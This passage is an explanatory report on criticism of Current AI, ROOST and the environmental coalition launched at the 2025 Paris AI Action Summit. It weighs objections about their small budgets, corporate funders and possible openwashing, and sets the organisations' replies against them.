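# Civil-society criticism of the public-interest AI initiatives launched at the 2025 Paris summit

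## What was launched in Paris and who objected

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, governments, foundations and technology companies launched several bodies to build or fund artificial intelligence in the public interest. The largest is Current AI, a nonprofit foundation that started with $400 million in commitments. Two others are ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that makes free online-safety software, and a coalition on AI's environmental footprint. Civil-society groups and academics welcomed some of this but criticised much of it, mostly over how much money the new bodies have, who supplies it, and whose chips and data centres the work will run on.

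### The summit and its declaration

France hosted the Paris summit and India co-chaired it. Two smaller summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, had dealt mainly with the dangers of the most capable AI systems. The French organisers wanted a wider agenda and chose five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and international governance. They also invited far more people. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 participants, while more than 1,000 came to Paris. In *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs counted 500 representatives of civil-society organisations and 468 company executives.

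In the summit's final declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the signatories listed avoiding market concentration among their priorities and announced a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". The platform would support existing public and private projects and make the field less fragmented by helping with data, model development, auditing, computing power, talent and financing. The declaration includes no budget for this work and does not mention Current AI, although the foundation's programme includes much of the same work.

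About 60 governments and international bodies signed the summit statement. The Canadian copy lists 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61 signatories shortly after the summit, and the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs listed 64 by May. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined for different reasons. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions of national security. The Trump administration reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, although Axios reported in *Paris AI summit forecast* that Biden administration officials had contributed to the draft.

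Much of the disappointment that followed was about the summit's retreat from safety rather than public-interest AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it found the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Critics of Current AI and its related projects start instead from a concern about who already owns and directs AI.

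### Current AI's money and purposes

Martin Tisné, founder of the Current AI foundation, also ran the AI Collaborative, a philanthropic organisation within eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's Omidyar Network, and was France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit. The AI Collaborative and the French government were then listed first among Current AI's funders.

The launch press release, which the MacArthur Foundation published as *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership to promote public interest AI* (2025), calls the $400 million an "investment". Kahn's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation to support public interest AI* (2025) describes it as an endowment, and Lomas's *Google-backed public interest AI partnership launches with $400M+ for open ecosystem building* describes it as pledges. An endowment is capital that a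 foundation already holds, but the launch documents show only that, as of February 2025, backers had promised Current AI the money. "Commitment" is the safer term for money promised, and "disbursement" for money paid out.

Sources also differ on the fundraising target. Lomas reported a plan to raise $2.5 billion over five years on top of the first $400 million. The MacArthur Foundation, a founding partner, put the total target at $2.5 billion, which would leave $2.1 billion to raise. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from one of the funders.

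The foundation planned to make grants for data, openness and accountability. Its data grants would widen access to valuable and locally relevant datasets in fields such as health, education and the media. Tisné considered this the most important of the three areas, or at least the most neglected. He told Kahn that the bottleneck for public goods in AI was data, not computing power. Much of the data that could help researchers treat cancer, or help citizens analyse government policy, is not on the internet. Governments often hold it but have no easy way to share it, and in other cases they could create datasets that no company can. Either way, he said, the work would have to protect privacy.

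Openness meant paying for open standards and tools that other developers can adapt. Tisné also wanted to support smaller models for particular uses, arguing that they consume less energy and are easier for developers to check for bias. He thought the market could still move towards either a few firms with proprietary models or wide access through open ones. The accountability money would go to transparency, audits of models and datasets, and public engagement.

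The three areas do not include computing power, but President Emmanuel Macron promised in the same press release that Current AI would give its partners access to "data, infrastructures and computing power". Macron and Tisné described somewhat different foundations on the day of the launch, and the difference is directly relevant to one of the later objections.

### Who pledged what

The press release sorts the backers into four groups.

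| Group | Members | What they undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Core partners | AI Collaborative, French government, Google, MacArthur Foundation, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Salesforce, Ford Foundation | Main funding, with no amount for any one of them |
| Country partners | Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia, Switzerland | Support for the partnership, with no sums attached |
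| Supporters | Hugging Face, Instacart, Norrsken Foundation, Pleias, Sakana AI | Backing of an unstated kind, probably with less money, as Kahn inferred |
| Champions | Eleven individuals, among them Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman | Public endorsement |

How much the countries other than France contributed is unclear. According to the news agency report *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* (2025), part of the $400 million came from Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria as well as France. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs described a weaker commitment, in which ten governments, including India's, had signed a charter to support Current AI and defend public-interest AI. Signing the charter did not necessarily require them to contribute money. Euronews (2025) put the number of governments at eleven.

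Reports differ on whether France's own share was €100 million or $100 million. The press release gives only the total, and French official sources do not help much. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, told a parliamentary committee in March 2025 that the foundation had an initial €400 million, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), and the foreign ministry used the same figure in May. Officials seem to have replaced the dollar sign with a euro sign without converting the amount, and something similar may have happened to France's contribution.

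The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind is building AI's 'public option'*, from July 2026, is more specific and reports that the French government seeded the foundation with €100 million. The euro figure is likelier because France budgets in euros, but the launch documents do not confirm it. The difference is small. At the rate Euronews used in February 2025, when $400 million came to €387 million, €100 million was worth about $103 million. In either currency, France supplied roughly a quarter of the opening commitments.

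The remaining three quarters are harder to trace. The launch documents do not show whether Google and Salesforce promised a token sum or a large part of the total, so critics and defenders of company funding both lack the figure they would most want.

### ROOST and the sustainability coalition

ROOST launched on 10 February, after incubation at Columbia University in New York. It builds free, open-source software that platforms can use to detect, review and report child sexual abuse material, and it offers engineers to help install the tools. It is meant for small companies and public-interest organisations that would otherwise have to write such software themselves. ROOST announced in its launch release, *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative to Provide Free, Open-Source Tools* (2025), that it had raised more than $27 million for its first four years. The founding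 partners included OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, alongside foundations such as Knight and McGovern. Discord's chief legal officer, Clint Smith, chaired the board.

France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union lead the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which is more a forum than a fund. Its members are supposed to share research and develop standards for measuring and reducing AI's environmental impact. Computer Weekly, in *AI Action Summit*, reported that the coalition started with 91 partners, including 37 technology firms and 11 countries. By May 2025 it had nearly 140.

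### The terms of the argument

Public-interest AI is AI that people build or fund to meet public needs rather than to earn a return. A clear example is a collection of recorded speech in a language with too few paying customers to interest a company. The critics dispute what qualifies in less clear cases, such as a safety tool paid for by the platforms that need it.

Public AI is a narrower idea, covering AI whose models, data or computing are publicly funded, openly available and in some way answerable to the public. Bloom, a language model that about a thousand researchers developed with support from France's national research centre, the CNRS, comes close. It also shows how fragile such projects can be. At a hearing five days before the summit, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), the deputy Sophia Chikirou asked what had become of Bloom and insisted that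 it no longer existed. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, correctly replied that anyone could still find it on Hugging Face, but that platform belongs to a private company.

Compute is shorthand for the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. A hospital with excellent patient records still needs compute to train a model on them, and will often rent it from a cloud company. Benoît Tabaka of Google France told the deputies that a firm wanting to develop models must raise tens or even hundreds of millions of euros, largely because compute is expensive.

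Critics use "capture" to mean steering a public body or programme towards the interests of the companies it should check or counterbalance. Suppose a fund for auditing AI systems takes a company's money and then never pays for an audit of that company's products. This can count as capture even if nobody ordered it, since the staff may have learned which proposals cause trouble.

Openwashing is calling a system or programme open while withholding what others need to inspect, rebuild or control it. One example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled the industry a few weeks before the summit. Several speakers at the hearing praised the model as open source. Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the French foreign ministry speaking in a personal capacity, objected that the company had not published all the data and that states can exploit the open-source label for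 political ends.

### The critics

Current AI had supporters outside government and industry from the beginning. Mitchell Baker, chair of the Mozilla Foundation, told Computer Weekly that the world needs AI infrastructure "beyond private, purely profit-driven AI" and saw the Paris talks as progress. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital was more enthusiastic. He argued that while there are plenty of ethics committees and think tanks, Current AI was the first public institution to act globally to create AI assets, and that it had a mandate and a budget.

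Several researchers and advocacy groups were less persuaded. The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation, studies the power of large technology companies and wants governments to curb it. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist known for auditing the datasets used to train AI models, leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber, of McGill University in Montreal, study how governments adopt AI and how much say citizens get. AlgorithmWatch, with offices in Berlin and Zurich, investigates how automated decisions affect people. Access Now defends human rights online, including in many of the poorer countries that Current AI hopes to serve.

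Several of these critics took part in the summit, and several approved of parts of what came out of it. They do not all share the same objections. Someone who thinks $400 million is far too little presumably wants a bigger Current AI, whereas someone who thinks the whole programme copies corporate aims may see little good in enlarging it.

Critics have raised three objections to the initiatives. The first is that the money is too small to matter beside plans such as Stargate, a private US data-centre venture with a planned $500 billion, or InvestAI, the European Union's scheme to mobilise €200 billion. The second is that the companies the initiatives are meant to counterbalance are helping to fund them. The third, which AI Now in particular has pressed, is that public-interest AI will depend on infrastructure those companies control and so end up serving their aims.

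## The objection that the money is too small to matter

The complaint about size came mostly from journalists. In a report on the launch, Lomas described Current AI's funds as "small beer" by the standards of AI investment, since Macron had just promoted a private package of around $112 billion for France and American plans ran to $500 billion. In July 2026 The Next Web called the foundation's spending "modest so far" and left open whether a nonprofit could out-build companies that give their models away to win market share. Both articles also gave Current AI's answer, and neither argued at length that the effort was symbolic.

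Civil-society groups wrote surprisingly little about the size of the funding. The closest to this objection is Schoemaker's *Where Are All The People?*, a blog post for the advisory firm Caribou. He wrote that Current AI "offers hope" but would have to show that it could affect the field as a whole. He also reported a general feeling after the summit that its few references to people, including the launch of Current AI, were "welcome, but not enough". That complaint concerned the summit's priorities rather than the fund's budget.

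Other critics had different concerns. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* objects to a handful of firms controlling AI infrastructure and to governments courting them. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Action Summit in Paris* argues against putting more money into ever larger models, and Birhane thinks more resources are the wrong remedy.

A reader therefore has to piece the full case together. Ayah Bdeir, Current AI's chief executive since January 2026, wants a "public option" for AI that is open and free to anyone. The leading private systems cost billions of dollars to build and run, and Current AI's $400 million fund cannot pay for anything comparable. The governments behind the fund also promoted far larger commercial investments, so they could present the summit as serving the public interest at very little cost to themselves.

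Tisné, the foundation's founder, conceded part of this objection a year after the launch. In his essay for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), he wrote that platforms such as Current AI need "a commensurate scale of resources and talent".

### Plans, pledges and spending

The table compares Current AI's opening commitments, and the $2.5 billion it hopes to reach, with the plans governments were promoting in early 2025. The percentages use the February 2025 exchange rate.

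| Plan | Announced sum | Source of the money | $400 million as a share | $2.5 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | $500 billion | Private | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| French package | €109 billion | Private | 0.36% | 2.2% |
| InvestAI, total | €200 billion | Public and private | 0.19% | 1.2% |
| InvestAI, public part | €50 billion | Public | 0.8% | 4.8% |

InvestAI's public part is the €50 billion that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced for AI-linked infrastructure, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). The Commission hoped companies would invest the other €150 billion. More than 60 European companies, led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, pledged to invest the same amount over five years. *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (Jackson, 2025) lists this pledge as an addition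 to InvestAI's €200 billion, but because the two amounts match, adding the pledge would probably count the same money twice.

Table.Media's *AI Action Summit* (2025) shows that the €109 billion French package consisted of private investment, and CSIS gave its period only as "the next few years". The French state was committing roughly €100 million of its own money. Macron could announce the private package without finding the money in the state budget, so the ratio between the two sums is a poor guide to what France chose to spend.

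All these percentages compare one pledge with another, and the pledges cover different periods. Current AI's $2.5 billion is a five-year target, while its first $400 million came with no published schedule. The money also serves different purposes. Bdeir told TechCrunch that her backers are "not investors, they're funders". Investors in a data centre expect to earn their money back from customers, whereas a grant can pay for a dataset that will never earn anything.

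More importantly, the cost of a data centre is a poor guide to the cost of recording speakers of a neglected language. The 0.08% figure is calculated correctly, but it would show that Current AI has too little money only if Current AI and Stargate were trying to build the same thing.

By late 2026, corporate spending made the gap look even wider. Google, one of Current AI's core partners, agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power from October 2026 to June 2029, according to a regulatory filing reported on The Verge's *Ai artificial intelligence* page (2026). The total is about $30 billion, and Current AI's opening commitments of $400 million would cover 13 days of it. SpaceX put $15.8 billion into AI in its first quarter as a public company, according to the newsletter This Week in NLP, which cited Gizmodo. That is nearly 40 times Current AI's opening commitments.

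The European plans grew too. At the Paris summit the Commission had earmarked €20 billion of InvestAI for four "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train the most complex models. In November 2026 von der Leyen spoke of seven for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Each would cost about €4.3 billion on average, which is more than Current AI hopes to raise in total and about 11 times what its backers promised at the start. Like the InvestAI total, these sums are planned, not spent.

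### The first eighteen months

Whether the initiative was symbolic depends less on these ratios than on what it did with its money. For most of 2025 it had no permanent head. It announced an interim committee in May, and on 16 July Current AI (2025) posted that it was seeking "an initial CEO". In its vacancy notice, *CEO*, Current AI set a deadline of 18 August and asked for someone to take the organisation "from start-up to scale-up stage". Bdeir, who had led AI strategy at Mozilla and founded the educational electronics company littleBits, started as CEO in January 2026, eleven months after the launch, according to Graham's *Open Source Is Mischief*.

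The first product was a handheld device that runs AI without an internet connection. Current AI and Bhashini, the Indian government's translation project, demonstrated it on 20 February 2026 at the AI summit in Delhi. The Next Web reports that it is called Suno Sutra and works in 22 Indian languages.

Rest of World's *Open-source AI hardware could weaken Big Tech's grip on AI* describes the demonstration, which was aimed at people with impaired sight. The presenters asked the device in Hindi and English which chocolate bars were on a table, and it identified them correctly. Shailendra Pal Singh, a senior manager at Bhashini, said that running offline on limited hardware had not reduced its accuracy. However, Bhashini is a partner assessing its own product, and the demonstration used only one of the 22 Indian languages.

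The Indian government's own notice, Digital India's *Making AI for Everyone*, calls the device a prototype. The partners planned to publish the designs and building instructions so that others could adapt them. FinTech BizNews' *Multilingual Open-Source AI Prototype Presented* (2026) adds that the partners announced an innovation challenge encouraging engineering students and people early in their careers to build on it. The hardware therefore exists and other developers have a way to work on it, but neither the demonstration nor the challenge shows how many people use it.

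In June 2026, 16 months after the launch, Current AI gave $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Their projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. The grants equal 0.8% of the $400 million in commitments. Total spending must have been higher, because this figure excludes salaries and the cost of Current AI's own products, but The Next Web reported no other round of grants.

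This record looks thin even beside other charitable funders, which are a much fairer comparison than Stargate:

- The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, itself a backer of Current AI, made 149 AI grants worth more than $75 million in 2025, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025).
- Humanity AI, a pooled fund of American foundations, gave $8 million in its first round in May 2026 and set aside $10 million for an open call, as Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) records.
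- The OpenAI Foundation awarded $50 million to 163 American nonprofits in October 2026, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). It had launched an earlier fund of the same size in 2025.

McGovern and the OpenAI Foundation are less comparable to Current AI because McGovern had an established grant programme and the OpenAI Foundation was on its second round. Humanity AI is the closest match because it also pools several funders' money and was making its first grants. It gave two and a half times as much as Current AI. However, Current AI's opening commitments are large for a charitable fund, at more than five times what McGovern gave to AI projects in 2025. The better-founded complaint is that so little of that money had reached anyone.

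Some of the foundation's other work is free to use and could be quite widely useful. In early July 2026 it published the Open Source AI Gap Map, an index of open-source AI projects. Willison (2026), in *Open Source AI Gap Map*, counted 421 products covered in detail in the first version: 266 software tools and libraries, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects, from 228 organisations. Another 24,400 items had no category or score yet, so Current AI had researched under 2% of what it had found. Willison, a software developer, was more excited by the underlying data than by the map. Current AI had released 1,184 data files and the scripts behind them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. A funder could use the map to avoid paying for something that already exists, though its value will depend on whether the foundation keeps it up to date.

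Current AI's recruitment notices explain some of the delay. In *VP Programmes*, a 2026 advertisement for someone to run its grants, the foundation said it was still in "start-up mode" and wanted candidates who had managed portfolios of more than €100 million a year. If that indicates the pace Current AI has in mind, the opening commitments would last about four years, and the first grants were a very small start. In August it was still hiring for basic financial administration. In that notice, *Finance & Operations Associate* (2026), Current AI warned applicants that sometimes "there is no process yet". It also mentioned an annual audit and separate financial reports for each funder, but neither would let outsiders follow the money unless Current AI also published its accounts.

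Bdeir told Hala Hanna of MIT Solve, in the podcast interview that Graham wrote up, her own explanation: Current AI is complicated to run because it is a technology company, a philanthropy and a government organisation at once. That is plausible, since a fund with public money and several kinds of donor needs contracts and controls before it can pay anyone. But she also said that there is only "a short period" in which to stop a few companies from deciding how people experience AI, and by that reasoning the lost year matters.

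It is fair to call the organisation slow, but "symbolic" is still too strong, because it has built a working prototype, paid four groups and released data that others can use.

### Bdeir's reply

When TechCrunch asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir said, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm." She had made the same case to Rest of World a few months earlier, arguing that the constant push for the biggest data centre and the most powerful model does not serve the whole world, and that people with poor or no internet access need AI that is small, portable and cheap to run. Current AI builds where it thinks nobody else will invest because the work is "not financially viable".

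If a language has few paying customers, a company may never recover the cost of collecting good data in it, even when the cost is low and the benefit to speakers is high. Audit tools are also hard to fund through sales, because many of the people they protect will never buy one. A modest grant can change the outcome in such cases. If Current AI split its first grants evenly, each organisation received about $800,000, which would come to no more than $16,000 for each of the African languages in the Kenyan, Lebanese and Brazilian round. A dataset at that price would probably be small, but it could still be very useful to developers who have none.

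Bdeir acknowledged that large companies already build multilingual models, but objected that they do it "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context". For some Indigenous languages, she said, missionary translations of the Bible become training data before the community has agreed. So Current AI also offers control over data, which is harder to count than the languages covered. She admitted, though, that none of the four grantees had fully worked out who owns the data.

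Tisné made the fullest case for spending on something other than computing power. In his essay for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, he argued that models of similar ability are becoming commodities and that, for most public uses, the value lies in the products people build on them. Those products need suitable data. Chip performance for the price has doubled roughly every two years, but he thought methods of sharing data safely had largely stalled. His example was breast cancer. Researchers looking for a cure would need records of how patients fared under treatment, and probably genetic data as well. Patients will share these only if they trust that no insurer, lender or employer can use the data against them, and more chips would not create that trust.

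He made a similar point about open-source software. Large companies pay for the prominent projects they use, while volunteers maintain many of the less visible components those projects depend on. A small amount of money could make a large difference to those components. He named ROOST as one of the few groups already filling such a gap. Its $27 million over four years is less than $7 million a year, which is a reasonable budget for a set of shared software tools but far too small for training leading models.

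Current AI also hoped to influence how others spend. At the launch, Tisné told Lomas that he wanted a financial vehicle that would provide "a North Star for public financing". If governments followed its lead, its effect would be greater than that of its own grants alone. This part of the reply is the hardest to assess because it depends on money that others have not yet committed.

Some outside organisations accepted the general approach. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include large technology companies, welcomed Current AI's focus on open datasets, smaller models and accountability, and called coordinated work in these areas "crucial". The writer was not a detached observer, having sat on the summit's steering committee. Schoemaker, writing for Caribou, gave a more cautious welcome. His response is perhaps more useful because it sets a condition that Current AI could fail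 to meet, which is that it must change the direction of AI development and not only fund good projects.

Bdeir's reply is sound for projects that fill particular gaps. A speech dataset, an offline device or an audit tool can succeed without matching what others spend on data centres, and critics who call such work inadequate have to show that it fails the people it is for.

The reply is much weaker as a defence of the foundation's larger ambition. Bdeir told Hanna that Current AI's mission is to build and coordinate a complete public-interest system, from hardware to applications, as an alternative to the existing one. Computing capacity is central to such a project. Schoemaker cited analysts who think Africa, which has 155 data centres, may need as many as 700 to be independent of the large cloud companies.

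Current AI can download and adapt an "open-weight" model, whose trained parameters are public, instead of training a leading model from scratch. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about three months on average, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*. But the centre argues that the leading companies' advantage lies increasingly in what surrounds the model, including the infrastructure to run it, safety tools and the capacity to improve it quickly.

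Those costs continue for as long as people use the service. This Week in NLP noted that OpenAI reports more than a billion users. With $400 million, a public option that reached as many people could spend about 40 cents on each of them in total.

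## The objection that the companies are on both sides

Google and the business-software company Salesforce sell AI and also help fund a foundation meant to give the public an alternative to commercial AI. OpenAI and Google are founding partners of ROOST, and the chip designer Nvidia and the computer company IBM belong to the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI. Critics worry that these companies will steer the new bodies away from anything that threatens their own interests.

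The companies could control decisions through board seats or conditions on their grants. They could also shape the agenda so that the money pays for datasets and tools but doesn't reduce their market power. Or they could leave the work alone and take credit for supporting openness while spending very little.

Critics rarely made the charge outright. The reporter of Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* used the word "capture" to summarise the views of two people who had otherwise welcomed Current AI. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), found the public money promising but wanted a proper definition of "public interest", so that narrow corporate interests could not take over the term. Gaia Marcus directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. Marcus, who herself used the phrase "public interest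 washing", thought Current AI would need many kinds of funder to stay independent and would have to be very open about how it used its money and time.

### Board seats and conditions on grants

Andrew Strait, Marcus's colleague at the Ada Lovelace Institute, expected Current AI's funders to pull it in different directions. He told Computer Weekly that the challenge would be "who sits in their governance board, who sits in the steering committee". An outsider judging the companies' influence would want to know who chose the directors, how the foundation handles conflicts of interest, and what its agreements with company donors say. If a company could veto grants, or had restricted its gift to uses it liked, that would be fairly direct evidence of control.

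Current AI does not appear to have published rules on board seats, voting or donors' conditions. Its launch press release lists partners and funding areas but mentions none of these. Current AI had no permanent head for most of its first year, so the membership of the interim committee it announced in May 2025 mattered more than it would have at an established charity. The only hint of donors' conditions is a 2026 job advertisement that mentions separate financial reports for each funder, which is weak evidence because charities write such reports for unrestricted grants too.

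Other bodies that take company money do publish their rules. Partnership on AI explains in *Transparency and Governance* that its bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit representatives on the board, and that partners contribute to decisions but "never individually dictate". Some critics may still find a half-corporate board too corporate, but they can at least argue about a written rule, whereas Current AI has published no comparable rule.

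More is known about ROOST, whose board chair at the launch was the chief legal officer of Discord, a founding partner. That gave Discord a real share of control, whatever anyone's intentions. How much this matters depends on whether Discord and the software's other users want different things. Large platforms and small forums want much the same thing from tools that detect child sexual abuse material, which is that they work. The platforms' interests would differ from the public's if researchers asked ROOST for software to measure how much abuse each platform misses. If the board rejected such a project to protect its members, that would be a clear case of capture, but none of the critics has reported one.

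At Current AI, the best-documented overlap involves smaller companies. The press release names Sakana AI, a Japanese company, as a supporter and its chief operating officer, Ren Ito, as a champion. By July 2026, according to The Next Web, Current AI had a deal with Sakana to build shared open AI systems for Japanese and for communities in poorer countries that the big models don't serve. Hugging Face is also a supporter, its chief executive is a champion, and it was one of ten organisations that assembled Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that Current AI launched in Geneva in July 2026.

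None of this is improper in itself. A foundation that wants to build open AI will naturally work with companies that make it, and The Next Web does not report that Current AI paid either company. Neither is one of the giants the foundation hopes to counterbalance. Still, it is reasonable to ask whether other companies had a chance at the Sakana deal, and a published conflict-of-interest policy would help answer that.

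### What the money is for

A company does not need a board seat if the foundation's goals already suit the company. Just before the summit, Fortune (2025) reported that ten technology executives and investors had signed an open letter asking for "new global public goods in AI", including public datasets and incentives to develop small models. The signatories supported Current AI, whose press release gives their number as eleven and lists them as its champions. One, Fidji Simo, ran Instacart and sat on OpenAI's board.

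The letter and Current AI's programme are very similar. The foundation funds data, openness and accountability, all of which an executive at a dominant AI company could support without fearing for the business. None of these areas covers competition policy, although the governments at the summit had listed avoiding market concentration among their priorities.

Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber were members of the summit's working group on public-interest AI. Within a week of the summit, they complained in *The Paris AI Summit* (2025) that claims about AI in the public interest had been "largely reduced to data infrastructural support for small and medium-sized enterprises". Their own idea of the public interest includes privacy, dignity and labour, and enough civic engagement to halt AI systems that the public finds problematic. They thought the organisers had undervalued public participation.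 Civil-society groups had once again needed to organise their own events, such as a symposium on participatory AI, to bring in citizens and people without technical expertise.

In the op-ed, Brandusescu and Sieber also warned that "private sector influence can eclipse public sector power" in public-private partnerships, because companies know more about the technology than governments do and pursue profit, while governments are supposed to be accountable to the public. They were writing about partnerships in general, prompted by a panel at which the head of the data company Scale AI called such partnerships "the future of AI". They feared that these partnerships could end up setting standards and risk levels and evaluating new models, which would hollow out government further.

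The first of their reasons applies quite well to Current AI, which spent its first year hiring basic staff while its corporate partners employed many of the world's leading AI researchers. But the op-ed mentions Current AI only briefly and gives no example of a proposal that a company blocked or weakened. It is good evidence that two members of the working group thought the agenda was too narrow, but much weaker evidence of who narrowed it.

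Tisné's case for focusing on data has nothing to do with protecting Google, so the fact that companies like what the foundation funds is not enough to show that they influence it. A pattern in the applications it rejects would be stronger evidence, for instance if it regularly funded datasets and turned down work on the market power of cloud companies. Current AI would have to publish some account of its rejections before anyone could see such a pattern.

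Abeba Birhane's concern applies whatever anyone's motives are. She spoke on a panel about public-interest AI at the summit and set out her views in AI Accountability Lab's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*. In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, she argued that current approaches amount to giving people more AI tools or giving companies more or better data for their models. If Current AI pays for an open dataset in an African language, Google can train on it too, with far more computing power than a university in Nairobi has.

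The first grants only partly fit this description. A company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to fund the audit tools, and Google cannot simply collect Indigenous data that stays offline in the Amazon. But the grants were too small to show much about where most of the money will go.

### Credit at little cost

Google and Salesforce appear in the launch documents beside the Ford and MacArthur foundations, and that association has some value to them whatever Current AI does later. The association could not have cost Google much. Even if Google had promised all the money that France did not, which is extremely unlikely, its share would have been about $300 million, roughly what it has agreed to pay SpaceX for ten days of computing power.

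The timing was also convenient for Google. In its response to the summit, Access Now pointed out that Google had, the week before, revised the ethical guidelines that had ruled out using its AI for surveillance or weapons. Access Now did not accuse Google of joining Current AI to distract from this. To support that accusation, a critic would need to show that Google used the partnership in its lobbying or publicity, for example to argue that governments need not regulate the company.

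The sustainability coalition is much easier to criticise. AlgorithmWatch's directors, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, attended the summit and concluded that the coalition's founding document would "merely feign resolve in the face of the climate crisis", because it contained no enforceable obligations and stressed that every effort was voluntary. They wrote that AlgorithmWatch generally does not take part in "window-dressing activities", at least until it has proof that an initiative lives up to its name. AlgorithmWatch instead joined a coalition of more than 100 civil-society organisations that want AI to stay within environmental limits.

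Access Now reached nearly the same verdict on the official coalition, which it thought weak from the outset because it was non-binding and unfunded. Nvidia and IBM could therefore join without accepting any limit on their energy use. Nvidia has an obvious interest here, since it makes its money from data-centre chips. The coalition's defenders can fairly say that a forum for measurement standards has to include the companies that hold the measurements. That defence would be convincing if the companies published comparable figures for their energy and water use, but membership does not require them to.

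Both groups were more positive about Current AI. AlgorithmWatch called it "an encouraging sign" that some of the summit's money was going to such work. Access Now welcomed the fund, which it thought gave weight to civil society and could counter private monopolies over AI, and asked it to support digital-rights movements and the concerns of marginalised groups. So two of the summit's strongest critics did not see the fact that Google was one of the funders as a reason to reject the foundation.

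Access Now's main complaint was that the organisers invited few civil-society organisations to the official event, especially from the global majority (roughly, Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East), and favoured speakers from technology companies. This seems to conflict with the French foreign ministry's count, in which civil-society representatives slightly outnumbered company executives. Both may be right, since those representatives could have come from a much smaller number of mostly European organisations and could have attended without speaking.

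### Is it openwashing?

Current AI and ROOST both promise open tools, which raises the questions of how open those tools are and who gains from them. The fullest discussion of both questions is *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, which David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West published in Nature in 2024, before the summit. West also co-directs AI Now.

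According to the paper, openness at best lets outsiders examine a system, reuse it and build on it. Some systems that companies describe as open offer much less, such as a model that anyone can download but only under a restrictive licence. The paper also argues that even a fully open model needs data, labour, development software and a great deal of computing power, and that a few companies dominate the supply of these. Openness alone therefore does not reduce their power, and it can increase it if volunteers improve software that the companies then build into their own products.

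The Paris bodies do fairly well on the first part of this test:

- **The Open Source AI Gap Map** passes easily, because Current AI released the data and the scripts under a licence that allows reuse.
- **Suno Sutra**, the offline device, is open for others to build on, according to The Next Web, and it does not need a cloud service to run.
- **Alpha Chat** is harder to judge. Ten organisations each supplied a piece, including a model, safety tools and computing power. Anyone can copy open code, but they would have to find their own computing power, and they could examine the model fully only if its makers had also released the training data.
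- **ROOST's tools** are open source, but nobody can lawfully publish the abuse images needed to test them. Outsiders can read the code without being able to check for themselves how well it detects such material.

The Amazonian data is deliberately closed for the benefit of the people it describes, and nobody has claimed otherwise. None of these critics used the word "openwashing" about Current AI or ROOST, and it would be unfair based on the record so far.

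The second part of the argument is a bigger problem for both bodies. Strait made the same point to Computer Weekly without using the term. He said large companies have treated open-source communities as a source of free labour and "have every right to use the same open source projects for their own purposes". He also thought open tools could make competition more equal if they gave other organisations something private companies already had. ROOST's software seems to do this, since large platforms have long had safety tools that small ones could not afford to write.

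Linda Griffin of Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, told Computer Weekly that open source is not in the market leaders' commercial interest and that they have been "very good at briefing against it". Her view differs from Strait's, but the two are compatible, because a company may fight open competitors to its main product while supporting open datasets and safety tools that make the product better or cheaper to run. If so, the real test will be whether Google keeps paying when Current AI funds something that competes with it directly.

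### How well the replies hold up

Ayah Bdeir points out that her backers are funders and not investors, so Google will not receive dividends. That rules out one kind of conflict, but a company might still want other benefits, such as better data, a friendlier reputation or early knowledge of what a possible rival is building.

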